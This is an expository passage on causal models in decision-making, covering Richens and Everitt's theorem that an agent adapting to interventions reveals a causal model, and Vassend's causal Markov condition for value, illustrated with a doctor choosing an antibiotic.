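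The observer learns less from an imperfect agent. With a permitted regret of 0.5 points, the doctor without a test could switch anywhere between q = 0.5 and q = 0.7, so the observer could place her probability of a severe condition only between 0.40 and 0.67. With a permitted regret of 0.05, the range narrows to between 0.49 and 0.51. The observer may also miss weak causal relationships.

The theorem assumes that an agent adapts to interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Ambuehl and colleagues cite it as evidence that causal models are "often necessary for approximately optimal decision-making", in people as well as machines. Their claim goes further than the proof, because many agents face only a few kinds of change. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that adapts to fewer interventions would still reveal part of its causal model. They also expect the result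 to extend to decisions that affect the environment, but their proof does not cover these.

Because the records of condition and test fit an arrow in either direction, the theorem also implies that no learning method can guarantee good decisions after every intervention from those records alone. Such a guarantee requires other data or a further assumption.

"Learned" has a weak meaning here. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, but a doctor could follow a memorised list of switching points without having any graph in mind. To find out how a system stores the information, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study that did this with a neural network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered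 it, the predicted moves changed to match.

The doctor would make the same choices whether she thinks the drug is harmless or double-edged, so even perfect decisions after every intervention would not reveal which she believes.

### Utilities that follow the causal graph

Richens and Everitt's observer knows the agent's utilities in advance. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, but many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) suggests using the causal graph to narrow them down.

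The value that x adds to y is the value of having both, minus the value of y alone:

$$u(x\mid y)=u(x,y)-u(y)$$

Under the *causal Markov condition for value*, once a variable's direct effects are known, the value it adds does not depend on any other variable, except possibly its own direct or indirect causes. This reverses the ordinary causal Markov condition, in which the direct causes play that role. The total utility then splits into one term per variable, where chᵢ stands for the values of the direct effects of variable i:

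$$u(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_i u(x_i\mid \mathrm{ch}_i)$$

In Vassend's example, an antibiotic can relieve a patient's symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction, which a risk factor makes more likely. Once the doctor knows whether the patient had relief and whether there was a reaction, the risk factor makes no difference to the value of having given the antibiotic. Before then, it matters because it changes the chance of a reaction.

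Suppose high welfare is worth 100, relief is worth 10, and the antibiotic adds 5 when there is relief and no adverse reaction. A short hospital stay adds nothing, so the total is 115. If another drug prevents all adverse reactions, the doctor has to reassess only the antibiotic's own term. Vassend sets it at 2 for a patient with relief, which makes the total 112. In a larger model, with thirty two-valued variables that have at most three direct effects each, the doctor needs at most 30 × 16 = 480 local utilities, instead of one for each of more than a billion joint configurations.

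The condition applies only if the graph includes every common effect of its variables. Vassend derives the condition partly from the principle that the value of an intervention depends only on what it causes. Causal decision theorists will find this principle natural, but someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because of what the choice indicates may not. Vassend thinks the condition is plausible on other views of value too.

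Vassend's condition is harder to reconcile with a preference for equality. Suppose two patients in different towns have no effect on each other, and their recoveries have no common effect. The condition then requires that the value of one patient's recovery not depend on whether the other recovers. But someone who cares about equality may value one patient's recovery more if the other also recovers. An analyst could restore the condition by adding a common effect to the graph, such as resentment between the two families. An observer who sees only the person's choices between recoveries could not tell whether she values equality for its own sake or expects resentment that the graph leaves out.
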